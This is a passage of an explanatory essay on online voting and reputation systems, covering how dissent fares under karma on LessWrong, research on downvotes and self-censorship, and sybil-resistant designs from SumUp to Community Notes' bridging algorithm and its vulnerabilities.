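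Repetition is even harder to separate from dissent, because newcomers who doubt a community's main beliefs often start with the objections its members have heard most. Regular readers may reasonably want fewer of these comments. But familiar arguments for the consensus are repetitive too, and according to Raemon, weak comments making them still gain karma. People seem to mind repetition more when they disagree with the point being repeated.

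The head of LessWrong says that moderators are more lenient about restricting people who disagree with them, and encourages users to complain if this seems untrue. But the moderators do penalise some ways of reasoning, such as relying mainly on authority or refusing to speak in terms of probabilities. These rules are defensible, but they affect some views more than others, because an outsider unfamiliar with LessWrong's vocabulary is more likely to break them than a regular who shares the site's prevailing views.

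One restricted user thought their recent scores had fallen because they had argued against pausing AI development. A moderator replied that many of their comments made unsupported assertions and were mildly aggressive. Another user, who often found the comments frustrating, asked the moderators to relax the limit because few people on the site were willing to defend that view. The main weakness of judging a dissenter by average karma is that a comment can interest most readers only slightly and still be the best available statement of what they're missing.

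### How authors respond to downvotes

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, found that downvotes led people to write worse comments. They studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites: CNN, Breitbart, IGN (games) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment). They trained a program to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used the prediction as a measure of the quality of the text. Then they paired users with similar records whose comments had the same predicted quality but very different receptions, and compared what each wrote next.

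The quality of a user's next three comments fell after a bad reception, but a good reception made no consistent difference to quality. Users wrote about 30% more often after a bad reception and 20% more often after a good one, while those who got no votes wrote 15% less often. Users also downvoted others more in the week after a bad reception.

Readers seemed to judge an author's comments more harshly after an earlier one was poorly received. On CNN, the share of upvotes on the user's later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points lower than the program predicted from their text. The other sites showed the same pattern, although the exact size of the gap depends on how well the program judges text. Reputation may therefore be another reason why a dissenter's comments score low, since one unpopular comment may reduce the votes its author gets on the next, regardless of its content.

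The program predicted people's ratings only roughly. When people rated 171 comments without seeing who wrote them, its predictions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their ratings, compared with 12% for the real votes. The study also defined a bad reception as the lowest quarter on each site. On Breitbart, that could include a comment with 95% upvotes, which few commenters would experience as a punishment.

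These results offer some support for LessWrong's limits, which would stop downvoted users from writing more. But the results also suggest that the limits are riskier if voters downvote comments for the views they express rather than for poor writing. A good writer who gets unfair downvotes may write worse afterwards, and the worse comments will then seem to justify the limit.

It's less clear whether downvotes drive people away. In Cheng and colleagues' data from news sites, downvoted users stayed longer than upvoted ones, and people who got no feedback were the most likely to leave. Targets of malicious mass downvoting on LessWrong reported the opposite, and one user with a week-long posting limit said they were considering leaving. The news sites may differ because people there can enjoy arguing for its own sake. Disliked posts on LessWrong also drew replies, at least in older data. According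 to *experiment changing minds vs preaching to the choir*, posts at −1 averaged about 20 comments, compared with 9 for those at +1. The low scores may not have caused the extra comments, since a post at −1 may have had dozens of votes in each direction and one at +1 hardly any readers.

Other people never post their unpopular opinions. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit about topics they considered acceptable to discuss there. The final sample had 439 responses from 58 people. People were likely to post their opinion about half the time when they thought most of the community shared it, but only 28% of the time when they thought they were in the minority.

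The same people were also less willing to upvote someone else's comment they agreed with if it expressed a minority view. They were likely to do so 65% of the time, compared with 83% for majority views, even though Reddit votes are anonymous. If the 20 sceptics in the opening example held back in the same proportion, a typical comment on their side would score about −3.3 instead of −2. The survey asked about a hypothetical situation, so people's real behaviour may differ. But if the answers are roughly right, votes underestimate how many readers hold a minority view, which gives those readers even more reason to keep quiet.

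Zhao and colleagues also found that people were less willing to post minority views in communities where moderators removed more posts, and more willing in communities they considered diverse. These patterns are tentative because the study covered only twelve communities. Strict moderation may also be a response to hostile arguments that would have discouraged people anyway.

*Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of arguments about guns on Reddit, reports similar fears. Participants worried about joining in where most people opposed them, and sometimes even among people who shared their views, because they suspected outsiders of mass downvoting. The study suggests removing downvotes or hiding them from readers. Without downvotes, the two comments in the opening example would score 24 and 6 instead of 22 and −2. The minority comment would still rank lower, but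 it would stay visible and its author would face no penalty. However, readers could no longer bury spam or abuse, so moderators would have more work.

### A study with blind ratings

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to rate comments without seeing the authors' names or scores. They might collect pairs of comments from the same discussions, one supporting the forum's usual view and one opposing it. The two comments in each pair should have similar lengths and posting times, and authors with similar karma. Raters would judge how good the argument is, how polite it is and whether it adds anything new. The researchers could then fit

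*K* = *a* + *b*₁*Q* + *b*₂*T* + *b*₃*N* + *b*₄*D*,

where *K* is the comment's karma, *Q*, *T* and *N* are its ratings for argument, tone and novelty, and *D* is 1 for a dissenting comment and 0 otherwise. If quality, tone and repetition explain the low scores, *b*₄ should be close to zero. If voters punish disagreement itself, it should be clearly negative. Raemon's grid makes a more specific prediction, which the researchers could test by adding a term for *D* × *Q*: dissent should lower the score of weak comments and raise the score of strong ones.

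The raters would have opinions too, and might honestly find arguments against their own views less convincing. Half of them should therefore share the forum's usual view and half should reject it. If *b*₄ disappears only when the ratings come from those who share the forum's view, those raters probably have the same bias as the voters, and the result would be weak evidence about quality.

The study wouldn't need to be large. If the difference in karma within a pair has a standard deviation of 12 points, researchers would need about

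(2.8 × 12 / 3)² ≈ 125 pairs

to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. Separating several causes at once would take more, perhaps a few hundred pairs.

Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the comments, so an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could write several versions of one comment, changing only the conclusion, the tone or the author's apparent reputation, and show each version to a random group of consenting forum members. If a polite argument against near-term AGI scored lower than an argument for it with the same tone, structure and kind of evidence, quality and tone couldn't explain the gap.

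An easier test would use the forums' existing records, because LessWrong introduced agreement votes in June 2022 for comments only. If people had been using downvotes to express disagreement, the scores of dissenting comments should afterwards have risen relative to those of dissenting posts. The comparison would need to allow for other changes that year, such as the growing number of readers who came for AI.

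The forums could also ask voters why they voted as they did. A commenter on *getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* suggested sending a short question to a random sample of voters. Voters may not know their own reasons, so the answers would be most useful alongside blind ratings. If many people said they had downvoted a comment for its poor argument, but raters from both sides thought the argument was good, disagreement would be a more likely explanation for the downvotes.

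All these tests would miss the comments that people decided not to write. Learning about those would require asking forum members privately which opinions they hold back, as Zhao and colleagues did on Reddit.

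## What theory says about reputation systems and fake accounts

LessWrong and the EA Forum protect their votes mainly by catching cheaters. Moderators keep some thresholds secret and use data other users can't see, such as IP addresses. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) finds similar practices across online reputation systems and compares them to the ad hoc tricks people used to protect messages before modern cryptography. A modern cipher stays secure even if everyone knows how it works. The equivalent for a forum would be a published voting rule that gives nobody a reason to open a second account. Theorists call such a rule sybilproof and have worked out fairly precisely when one can exist.

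### Telling one person from many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how members of a network could tell whether two identities belong to different people if no central authority vouches for anyone. The only direct test is to give both identities tasks that one person couldn't complete at once, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ρ people.

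Even that limit holds only if the system tests every identity at the same time. If it tests them one after another, an attacker can reuse the same resources for each. For example, if a sign-up puzzle takes a minute, one person could open 60 accounts in an hour and then vote with all of them.

Members could vouch for one another instead, but if a network accepts anyone whom *q* members vouch for, *q* dishonest members can admit any number of false identities. A lone attacker can also show a different identity to each group of *q* members if the groups run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members and *q* = 5, the attacker gets 20 identities in. If every dishonest person did the same, a network that could survive a third of its identities being false could survive only one dishonest person in 60.

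Under the rules the Alignment Forum's team described in 2018, *q* was effectively 1, because a single promoted post or comment let its author start earning voting power. One dishonest member could in theory have promoted comments by any number of fake accounts. The moderators would probably have noticed in such a small group, but the rule itself would not have prevented it.

Unlike Douceur's network, a forum has a central authority, its operators, who could check everyone's identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely. Certification usually requires manual or in-person checks, and somebody has to deal with lost and stolen credentials. Newcomers would have to show identification before casting a first vote, and people who criticise their employers under a pseudonym would have to trust the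 staff with their names.

IP addresses work as a weak form of certification. Douceur warns that a system using them depends on whoever assigns the addresses, and can lose its protection through a change made for unrelated reasons, such as a privacy feature for IPv6, the newer type of internet address.

### Why treating every account alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful reputation formula can make extra accounts worthless if it treats all accounts alike. A forum that can't count people reliably therefore can't rely on such a formula to solve the problem.

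For the proof, we can treat the forum as a graph in which each account is a point and an arrow from one account to another means that the first trusts or upvotes the second. A reputation rule uses the graph to give each account a score. The rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that swapping two accounts' names just swaps their scores. It is rank-sybilproof if nobody can use extra accounts to match or overtake someone who ranked above them.

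*Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the argument. Suppose an attacker, *M*, ranks below a respected author, *H*. *M* creates a duplicate of every other account, including a duplicate *H*′ of *H*, and copies all the arrows, so that the duplicates upvote one another and *M* exactly as the originals do. The graph now has two identical halves that meet at *M*. A symmetric rule must give matching accounts in the two halves the same score, so *M* now controls an account, *H*′, that scores as high as *H*.

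The only symmetric rules that avoid this impossibility result are those that give everyone the same reputation. According to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), the result holds even if the attacker can add only one account rather than copy the entire forum, provided they can also divide the trust they receive between their accounts.

The theorem applies to formulas that use only the graph. Moderators have other evidence, so they can still catch attackers whom a forum's formula would reward. But no symmetric karma formula can make this moderation unnecessary.

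### What splitting an account gains

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) defines a symmetric mechanism as sybilproof if nobody has an incentive to take part more than once. What a person gets from one identity must be at least the sum of what they would get from several. For a forum that weights votes by karma, let *f*(*K*) be the strength of a vote from an account with karma *K*. The condition is then

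*f*(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + … + *K*ₙ) ≥ *f*(*K*₁) + *f*(*K*₂) + … + *f*(*K*ₙ).

The scale that jimrandomh and colleagues published for LessWrong fails this by a wide margin. Someone whose writing has earned 1,000 karma could have earned it under one name or several:

| Accounts | Karma in each | Strong vote of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 250 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 30 |
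| 100 | 10 | 2 | 200 |

Ten accounts have five times the voting power of one account with the same total karma, because vote strength grows more slowly as karma rises. This limits the influence of veterans, but it also means that the first 100 karma in a new account adds more strength than another 100 in an old one. Even an account with no karma adds a point when it votes.

A forum could remove the reward for splitting karma across accounts by making vote strength proportional to karma. At 6 points per 1,000 karma, an owner with 1,000 karma would have 6 points in total however they divided it. But someone with 100,000 karma would have a 600-point vote, compared with 13 now, and newcomers would have no vote until somebody upvoted them. Proportional weights would also bring back the runaway advantage of a majority faction. No other karma-based formula could remove the reward for splitting without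 giving high-karma accounts such strong votes. If an account with 1,000 karma gets 6 points, one with 100,000 must get at least 600, or its owner would do better with a hundred accounts of 1,000 each.

In practice, splitting takes work, because karma doesn't transfer between accounts and each account needs its own comments. But if ten new accounts strong-upvoted all of one another's comments, each would pass 100 karma after seven comments, without votes from anyone else. Moderators could easily spot this pattern, so the forum's main defence is again detection.

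Quadratic voting, which LessWrong uses in its annual Review, has a similar weakness. Casting *n* votes for one post costs *n*² points, so ten votes from one account cost 100. Ten accounts casting one vote each pay only 10 points in total. In general, *k* accounts that share the *n* votes equally pay

*k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*.

Because *n* votes for a post use *n*² points, an attacker who had to buy points with a fixed amount of money would get √*k* times as many votes from *k* accounts as from one. The Review is easier to exploit because every eligible voter receives points for free. If each account has 400 points, one account could cast 20 votes for a favourite post, and ten accounts could cast 200. The quadratic rule limits how much an honest voter gains by concentrating points on one post, but ten accounts still give an attacker ten times as many votes, just as they would under one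 vote per account.

The first Review required voters to have at least 1,000 karma. This made extra voting accounts hard to set up, since ten of them would need about 360 posts of average popularity, but it also kept newcomers from voting. The later practice of publishing separate results for high-karma users is a reasonable compromise. A post that did far better among low-karma voters would be worth checking for fake accounts, though it might just appeal to newer readers.

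### Trust from a fixed starting point

Cheng and Friedman's proof doesn't apply if the rule starts from a particular account that the operator trusts. The attacker can copy every other account, but can't make this one trust the copies.

One such rule, PathRank, scores accounts by their distance from *s* along the arrows. Paths from *s* reach an attacker's fake accounts only through the attacker, so the fake accounts can't shorten the path to any of the attacker's accounts. Loiseau lists PathRank as sybilproof for both scores and ranks.

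Another rule, max-flow, treats each arrow as a pipe whose width represents an amount of trust. An account's score is the most water that could flow to it from *s*. Any water that reaches an attacker's fake accounts must first come through the attacker's existing pipes, so the fake accounts can't raise the attacker's score or score higher than the attacker. But an account can still improve its rank by withdrawing its trust in another account. Suppose *s* trusts *A* with 5 units and *B* with 3, and *A* trusts *B* with 3. *A* scores 5 and *B* scores 6. If *A* withdraws its trust, *B* falls to 3 and *A* ranks above it.

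Tang found that manipulation-resistant rules tend to use less of the information in the graph. For instance, PathRank ignores how many independent people trust someone if one short path already leads to that person. An alignment researcher with one enthusiastic friend near *s* could outrank a researcher respected by thirty people slightly further away.

Fake accounts can still swing a forum's votes when its reputation system is sybilproof. Under max-flow, an attacker with a score of 5 could create a hundred fake accounts that also score 5 each. None scores higher than the attacker, but they can all vote. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore judge an attack by the combined reputation of all the attacker's accounts, and max-flow fails that test.

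### SumUp and a small trust graph

Tran, Min and colleagues, in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, designed SumUp to solve this problem. It measures one combined flow from a trusted vote collector to everyone who voted on an item, so the attacker's accounts have to share whatever capacity reaches them.

Here is a small example, with *s* as the vote collector and *M* as an attacker whom *F* trusts by mistake:

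```
s --> A --> C
      A --> D
s --> B --> E
      B --> F --> M --> 100 fake accounts
```

The collector hands out tickets, which set how many votes each link can carry. With six tickets, *s* gives three to *A* and three to *B*. Each keeps one and splits the other two between the next accounts along, so *C*, *D*, *E* and *F* get one each. They keep those, leaving none for *M*. Except for links from *s*, a link can carry one vote more than the number of tickets that passed along it, so the link from *F* to *M* can carry exactly one vote. *M* and the hundred fake accounts get one vote between them, and adding another thousand accounts wouldn't change that.

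Handing out more tickets can give the attacker more votes. If *s* handed out 14, *A* and *B* would get seven each, *F* would get three and pass two to *M*, and the attacker could cast three votes. With too few tickets, however, the collector would miss honest votes. SumUp therefore starts with a small number and doubles it when the votes collected on an item approach the limit.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on networks from YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network, each with 446,000 to 3 million accounts. They gave the attacker 100 links from honest users. On average, SumUp counted about one false vote per link and still collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. They also ran it on voting records from Digg, a news site, and found hundreds of suspicious articles that Digg had marked as popular. In a sample they checked by hand, at least half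 showed strong evidence of fake accounts.

The guarantee assumes that attackers can't easily get honest people to link to them, that few users vote on any item, and that the attacker isn't close to the collector. A research forum is much smaller than YouTube. If 20 of the Alignment Forum's 100 members vote on a post, the tickets have to cover a fifth of the network, and an attacker is much more likely to receive some of them.

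LessWrong also has no suitable record of who trusts whom. SumUp's links need the consent of both people and usually reflect a relationship outside the site. Upvotes would be easy to use as links, but an attacker could get an upvote by writing a decent comment. Co-authorship would be harder to fake, but it would leave out people who work alone.

SumUp would disadvantage groups of newcomers most. Suppose *M* is a genuine researcher from another field who has persuaded 100 colleagues to join the forum. The graph is the same as it would be if the colleagues were fake accounts, so they share one vote until other members link to them. SumUp also does little to limit coordinated voting by established members, since each has links of their own.

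When the collector marks a vote as malicious, SumUp penalises every link on the path to that voter and eventually cuts links with heavy penalties. This works well if the vote was for a virus or a corrupted file, because anyone can check the file. But if the vote was for a weak alignment paper, somebody would have to decide whether the voter was dishonest or just wrong.

### EigenKarma

EigenKarma, a prototype that volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development presented in 2023, calculates trust separately for each reader and has no overall karma score. When a reader upvotes an author, the author joins the reader's trust graph, and the people whom that author has upvoted gain a little of the reader's trust too. An attacker could collect a million votes from fake accounts without becoming more visible to a reader who doesn't trust any of those accounts.

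A simplified example shows the limits of this protection. Suppose a reader divides one unit of trust among accounts in proportion to their past upvotes for each, and each account passes on half of what it receives. The reader has upvoted *A* three times and *B* once, so *A* gets 0.75 and *B* gets 0.25. *A* has upvoted only *C*, who gets 0.375. *B* has upvoted only *M*, who gets 0.125.

If *M* then upvotes a group of fake accounts that all upvote *M*, some of the trust comes back to *M* and raises its score to about 0.167. The fake accounts together hold another 0.083. The total is 0.25, twice what *M* started with, regardless of how many fake accounts there are.

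The gain depends on how much trust each account passes on. Tran and colleagues note that systems based on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, let attackers multiply a score by up to 1/ε, where ε is the share of trust that returns to the starting point at each step. The limit is 2 when ε = 0.5, as in this example, and about 6.7 when ε = 0.15. A lower ε helps readers discover people further away in the network but gives an attacker more trust to recycle.

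Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, studied networks in which people do work for one another, such as file sharing. They proved that if a network fully trusts everyone its trusted members recommend, there is no limit to how much work an attacker can get relative to the work they do. In one example, an attacker does 10 units of real work and then claims that three fake accounts each did 10 units for the attacker. If the network trusts that report, the fake accounts can ask for work in return. A weaker form of passed-on trust can prevent the worst attacks, but attackers can always gain something. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, use decay to limit this gain without trying to eliminate it.

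LessWrong could supply the data for EigenKarma more easily than for SumUp, because it already stores who upvoted whom. But an upvote for a funny post doesn't mean the reader trusts its author to judge interpretability research. A forum would get a better signal by asking readers to name people whose technical judgement they trust, though fewer readers would answer than vote.

Readers wouldn't see new authors until someone in their network upvoted them, and readers with no voting history would need a default set of people to trust. Critics of the proposal therefore worried about gatekeeping and groupthink. They also found a privacy problem in the prototype, where someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. Hiding these trust links completely would be difficult, so people might become more careful about upvoting criticism of a colleague.

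### Influence limited by past accuracy

In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed an influence limiter, which lets raters change a recommendation only as much as their record of accuracy justifies, so it doesn't need information about who trusts whom.

The site keeps a prediction *q*, between 0 and 1, of whether an item will turn out to be good. Taking a new rating at face value would move the prediction to *p*. The limiter moves it only part of the way, to

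(1 − β)*q* + β*p*, with β = min(1, *R*),

where *R* is the rater's reputation. When the site learns the correct answer *ℓ*, which is 1 for a good item and 0 for a bad one, it changes *R* by

β[(*ℓ* − *q*)² − (*ℓ* − *p*)²].

The rater gains reputation if *p* was closer to the truth than *q*, and loses it if *p* was further away. Someone who repeats the current prediction gains nothing, so fake accounts can't all build reputations by copying one good rating.

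Suppose a newcomer starts with *R* = 0.0001 and gives a rating that would raise the current prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. With so little reputation, the newcomer moves it only to 0.50004. If the item is good, the bracket equals 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, so the newcomer's reputation grows by 24%. If the item is bad, the bracket equals 0.25 − 0.81 = −0.56, so the newcomer's reputation falls by 56%.

The limiter guarantees that no account can do more total damage than its starting reputation. Because squared error is convex, moving part of the way towards *p* improves the prediction by at least as much as the rater's reputation rises, or harms it by no more than the reputation falls. Since reputation can't go below zero, a thousand fake accounts starting at 0.0001 can add at most 0.1 to the site's total squared error, which is less than the 0.25 error of a single fifty-fifty guess.

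The drawback of this guarantee is that the site mostly ignores honest newcomers' early ratings. If each good rating raises a newcomer's reputation by 24%, it takes 43 good ratings to get from 0.0001 to full influence. Making the starting reputation ten times smaller adds only about 11 more, so the site can protect against many more fake accounts while losing relatively little extra information.

This works well for a film site, where a reader can watch a film and rate it the same evening. For alignment research, the nearest thing to a correct answer might be the LessWrong Review, which comes more than a year after a post. That delay postpones penalties as well as rewards. If an account can vote on 50 posts before the forum has judged any of them, it can do damage 50 times before it loses any reputation. The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to divide the account's influence among the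 pending posts. But then its reputation grows by only 24% per Review even if all 50 votes were good, and a newcomer needs 43 years to reach full influence.

Another problem with systems based on past behaviour is that an attacker can behave well for a while and then use the resulting reputation to cause harm, as Tran, Min and colleagues point out in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Rating*, an earlier draft of the SumUp paper. Under the influence limiter, an attacker can worsen the site's predictions by no more than they have already improved them. But the limiter treats all errors alike, so someone could rate fifty routine posts accurately, then use that reputation to distort the rating of one research proposal that a funder is about to consider.

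*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), an earlier version of Christiano's work, also limits the damage each malicious user can do, in communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Even with a limit per account, the total possible damage grows with the number of accounts, so it matters how difficult or expensive accounts are to get.

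### Voting when anyone can vote twice

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, asked in 2008 which voting rules would give nobody a reason to vote twice if extra accounts were free. He also required that voting never hurt the voter's own side and that the rule treat all voters and options alike. With two options, even the best such rule is almost useless. If everyone agrees, it picks their choice, and otherwise it flips a coin, even when the vote is 999 to 1.

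Suppose options A and B each have at least one vote. An extra vote for A can't raise A's chance of winning, or an A supporter would open a second account to cast it. It can't lower that chance either, or an honest A supporter would do better not to vote. So extra votes change nothing, and A must have the same chance in every divided result as it does at 1 to 1, which is a half because the rule treats the options alike. With three or more options, the best a rule can do is to pick two at random and apply the two-option rule to them.

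*On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) shows that, for a broad class of symmetric mechanisms, any goal a mechanism achieves while participants use fake identities could also be achieved by some sybilproof mechanism. Within that class, a designer therefore can't do better by accepting that people will use fake accounts and planning for it.

Liad Wagman and Conitzer showed that if each additional vote takes money or effort, the best rule that keeps fake votes unprofitable picks the majority's choice between two options almost every time in a large electorate. Suppose a place on the EA Forum's featured page is worth $100 to an author, and creating an extra account takes $1 worth of time and trouble. Each vote can then change the chance of being featured by one percentage point without making fake votes profitable. A simple version of the rule gives a post a 50% chance, plus one point for each vote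 by which its supporters outnumber its opponents. If 1,000 people vote and 55% are in favour, the lead is 100 votes, so the post is certain to be featured.

As with karma, specialist research would do worse than community posts. If 24 of 40 voters support a technical post, it leads by 8 votes and has a 58% chance of winning. A community post with the same 60% approval from 1,000 voters would lead by 200. To give small groups of experts reliable influence, a forum has to make every account more expensive, including a person's first, because it can't tell who already has one.

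Instead of charging a fee, a forum could require one worthwhile comment before someone can vote. This is little extra work for a sincere newcomer, since most people who want to vote on research also have something to say about it, but an attacker has to write a comment for every account. Someone has to judge whether each comment is worthwhile, and the requirement is only as strong as that judgment.

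A price that deters one person may not deter a group. If ten colleagues would each gain $100 from seeing their organisation's post featured, a $1 account that raises the post's chances by one percentage point is worth $10 to the group. Wagman and Conitzer also worked out the best voting rule that resists groups who share the cost of extra votes, and found that it picks the majority's choice much less reliably, even with many voters.

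## Ranking by agreement between opposed groups

Making accounts expensive does little to stop fifteen colleagues from upvoting one another's posts. Bridging addresses this by ranking items higher when people who usually disagree both rate them well, so a fifteenth upvote from the same circle adds very little.

The best-studied example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters with opposing views find it helpful. Until 28 February 2022, it used a form of majority rule. Meta has since adopted the same core algorithm.

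### How the model explains a rating

X doesn't ask raters about their politics, but infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the model. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

*r̂*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *a*ᵤ + *h*ₙ + *x*ᵤ*y*ₙ.

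Here *μ* is an overall mean, *a*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and *h*ₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The rater's viewpoint is *x*ᵤ and the note's is *y*ₙ. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software looks for values that make the squared prediction errors small, and it adds a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of *μ*, *a* or *h*, but only 0.03 times the square of a viewpoint. So when helpfulness and viewpoint could both explain a note's support, explaining it by viewpoint adds a smaller penalty. The basic rule is to publish a note if *h*ₙ is above 0.4 and *y*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

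Suppose raters A and B usually agree with each other and disagree with C and D. The model has placed A and B at −1 and C and D at +1. To keep the arithmetic short, we can fix *μ* and everyone's leniency at 0.17, close to the averages on X. Two new notes then get two Helpful ratings each:

| | A (−1) | B (−1) | C (+1) | D (+1) | *h*ₙ | *y*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | No rating | No rating | Helpful | Helpful | 0.11 | 0.54 |
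| Note 2 | No rating | Helpful | Helpful | No rating | 0.61 | 0 |

For note 1, a positive viewpoint raises the predicted ratings of both C and D, so the model attributes most of their support to viewpoint. But for note 2, any viewpoint that raised C's predicted rating would lower B's by the same amount, so only helpfulness can explain why both of them liked it.

If a hundred more people with C and D's viewpoint rated note 1 Helpful, its *h*ₙ would still be 0.11. If A and B did so instead, it would rise to 0.64. (The real system ignores notes with fewer than five ratings, and re-estimates the raters' values along with the notes'.)

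### Honest bias and bad raters in a simulation

Real data can't show how often this method makes mistakes, because nobody knows which notes are truly helpful or which raters are honest. So Truong and colleagues simulated ratings from invented notes and raters with known values, then ran X's published code on them. The simulated raters followed the model's own formula, with some randomness, so the algorithm's assumptions about people were correct in the simulation.

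When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. But real raters see only a small fraction of the notes. The main simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X. At least 30 to 40% of helpful notes stayed unpublished in this simulation, even under favourable conditions.

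The algorithm could make many more errors even when raters were honest. When they mostly rated notes from their own side, it missed more helpful notes and published more unhelpful ones. Both errors became less common when they mostly rated notes from the other side. If raters differed greatly in leniency, more than 80% of helpful notes stayed unpublished. If the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

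The researchers then added bad raters, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of notes that deserved publication.

| Behaviour of bad raters | Share of raters needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Act separately against all helpful notes | About 12% | No helpful notes published |
| Target helpful notes from one side | About 20% | No helpful notes from that side published, with the other side unaffected |
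| Target one side, under varying polarisation and bias among all raters | 5–19% | 90% of that side's helpful notes unpublished |

The second row assumes no polarisation and no preference for rating one's own side. X's filter for unreliable raters removes anyone whose ratings match the final outcomes less than two thirds of the time. It caught most bad raters while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they could change the outcomes the filter compared them against, so it no longer flagged them.

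On X, which had about 1.15 million raters in the researchers' data, 12% would be roughly 138,000 people. An attacker might need far fewer raters if those raters were very active. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings, and that the most active were also more politically polarised. When the researchers reran the algorithm without some of these raters, it selected different notes to show. Whether the public saw a note often depended on a few dozen raters.

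### Results on X

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after X stopped using majority rule. Raters' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided, even among people who took part in both periods. Their ratings of one another's notes also split less cleanly into two camps, although the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

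Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of the notes. Notes from the bridging period scored higher on average (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155). The new algorithm also produced verdicts on fewer notes. Other changes on X during those months may have contributed to all these results.

Less division among raters can be a bad sign. In September 2022, X began to reward raters for matching a note's final outcome, and new contributors had to earn enough of these rewards before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters in the smaller camp then moved towards the majority. The smaller camp's share of all raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members rated fewer notes on controversial topics relative to everyone else. These raters seem to have been guessing the outcome, which would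 undermine bridging because agreement between camps is informative only if each camp gives its own opinion.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model has allowed for their viewpoint and leniency, so a consistent dissenter would keep their influence. In a test on X's data, this cut the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only about 6%. However, predictable raters aren't necessarily honest, since someone who always votes down one side's notes can be very predictable.

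The viewpoint scale seems to capture real political divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared it with separate estimates of users' politics in 13 countries and found that it matched the main divide in each. Published notes had support from across that divide. But only 12% of proposed notes that called a post misleading were published, and 85% never received a verdict either way.

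X published notes on contested subjects least often. Around the 2024 US presidential election, it published 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. For notes about scams and impersonation, the rate was 39%. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the research organisation ISD, suggests that X may have to accept a low rate on controversial posts, because publishing more of those notes could erode public trust.

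Some people also appear to have tried to bury notes. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*, the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note Not Helpful. The note lost its Helpful status after about a day, but this doesn't prove that the request worked, since further honest ratings can have the same effect. Journalists found at least twenty similar requests from that channel and another.

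### X's later safeguards

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at X (2026) also studied how easily someone could fake agreement between camps. The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, so one person can run accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Bridging is therefore still vulnerable to false identities, as are the reputation formulas that theorists have studied.

Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% could have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The estimated cost was about $30 a note, almost all of it for the accounts. This applies to the core model alone, and X runs several further checks:

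- It looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and can drop those ratings or recalculate scores without them.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side.
- It compares a note's score with one based only on ratings that X itself asked contributors to give, and withholds the note if the two differ too much.

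X added the last check because of this research. Attackers can choose which notes to rate, but not which ones X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need roughly a hundred times as many accounts.

Selvam and colleagues mention the simulation by Truong and colleagues as concurrent work, but don't test the safeguards against the bad raters in that simulation. The last three checks make it harder to publish a note, so only the search for similar accounts could restore a helpful note that false ratings have pushed down. X's changes therefore address fake consensus much better than suppression, the main danger in the simulation.

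### What bridging would do on a research forum

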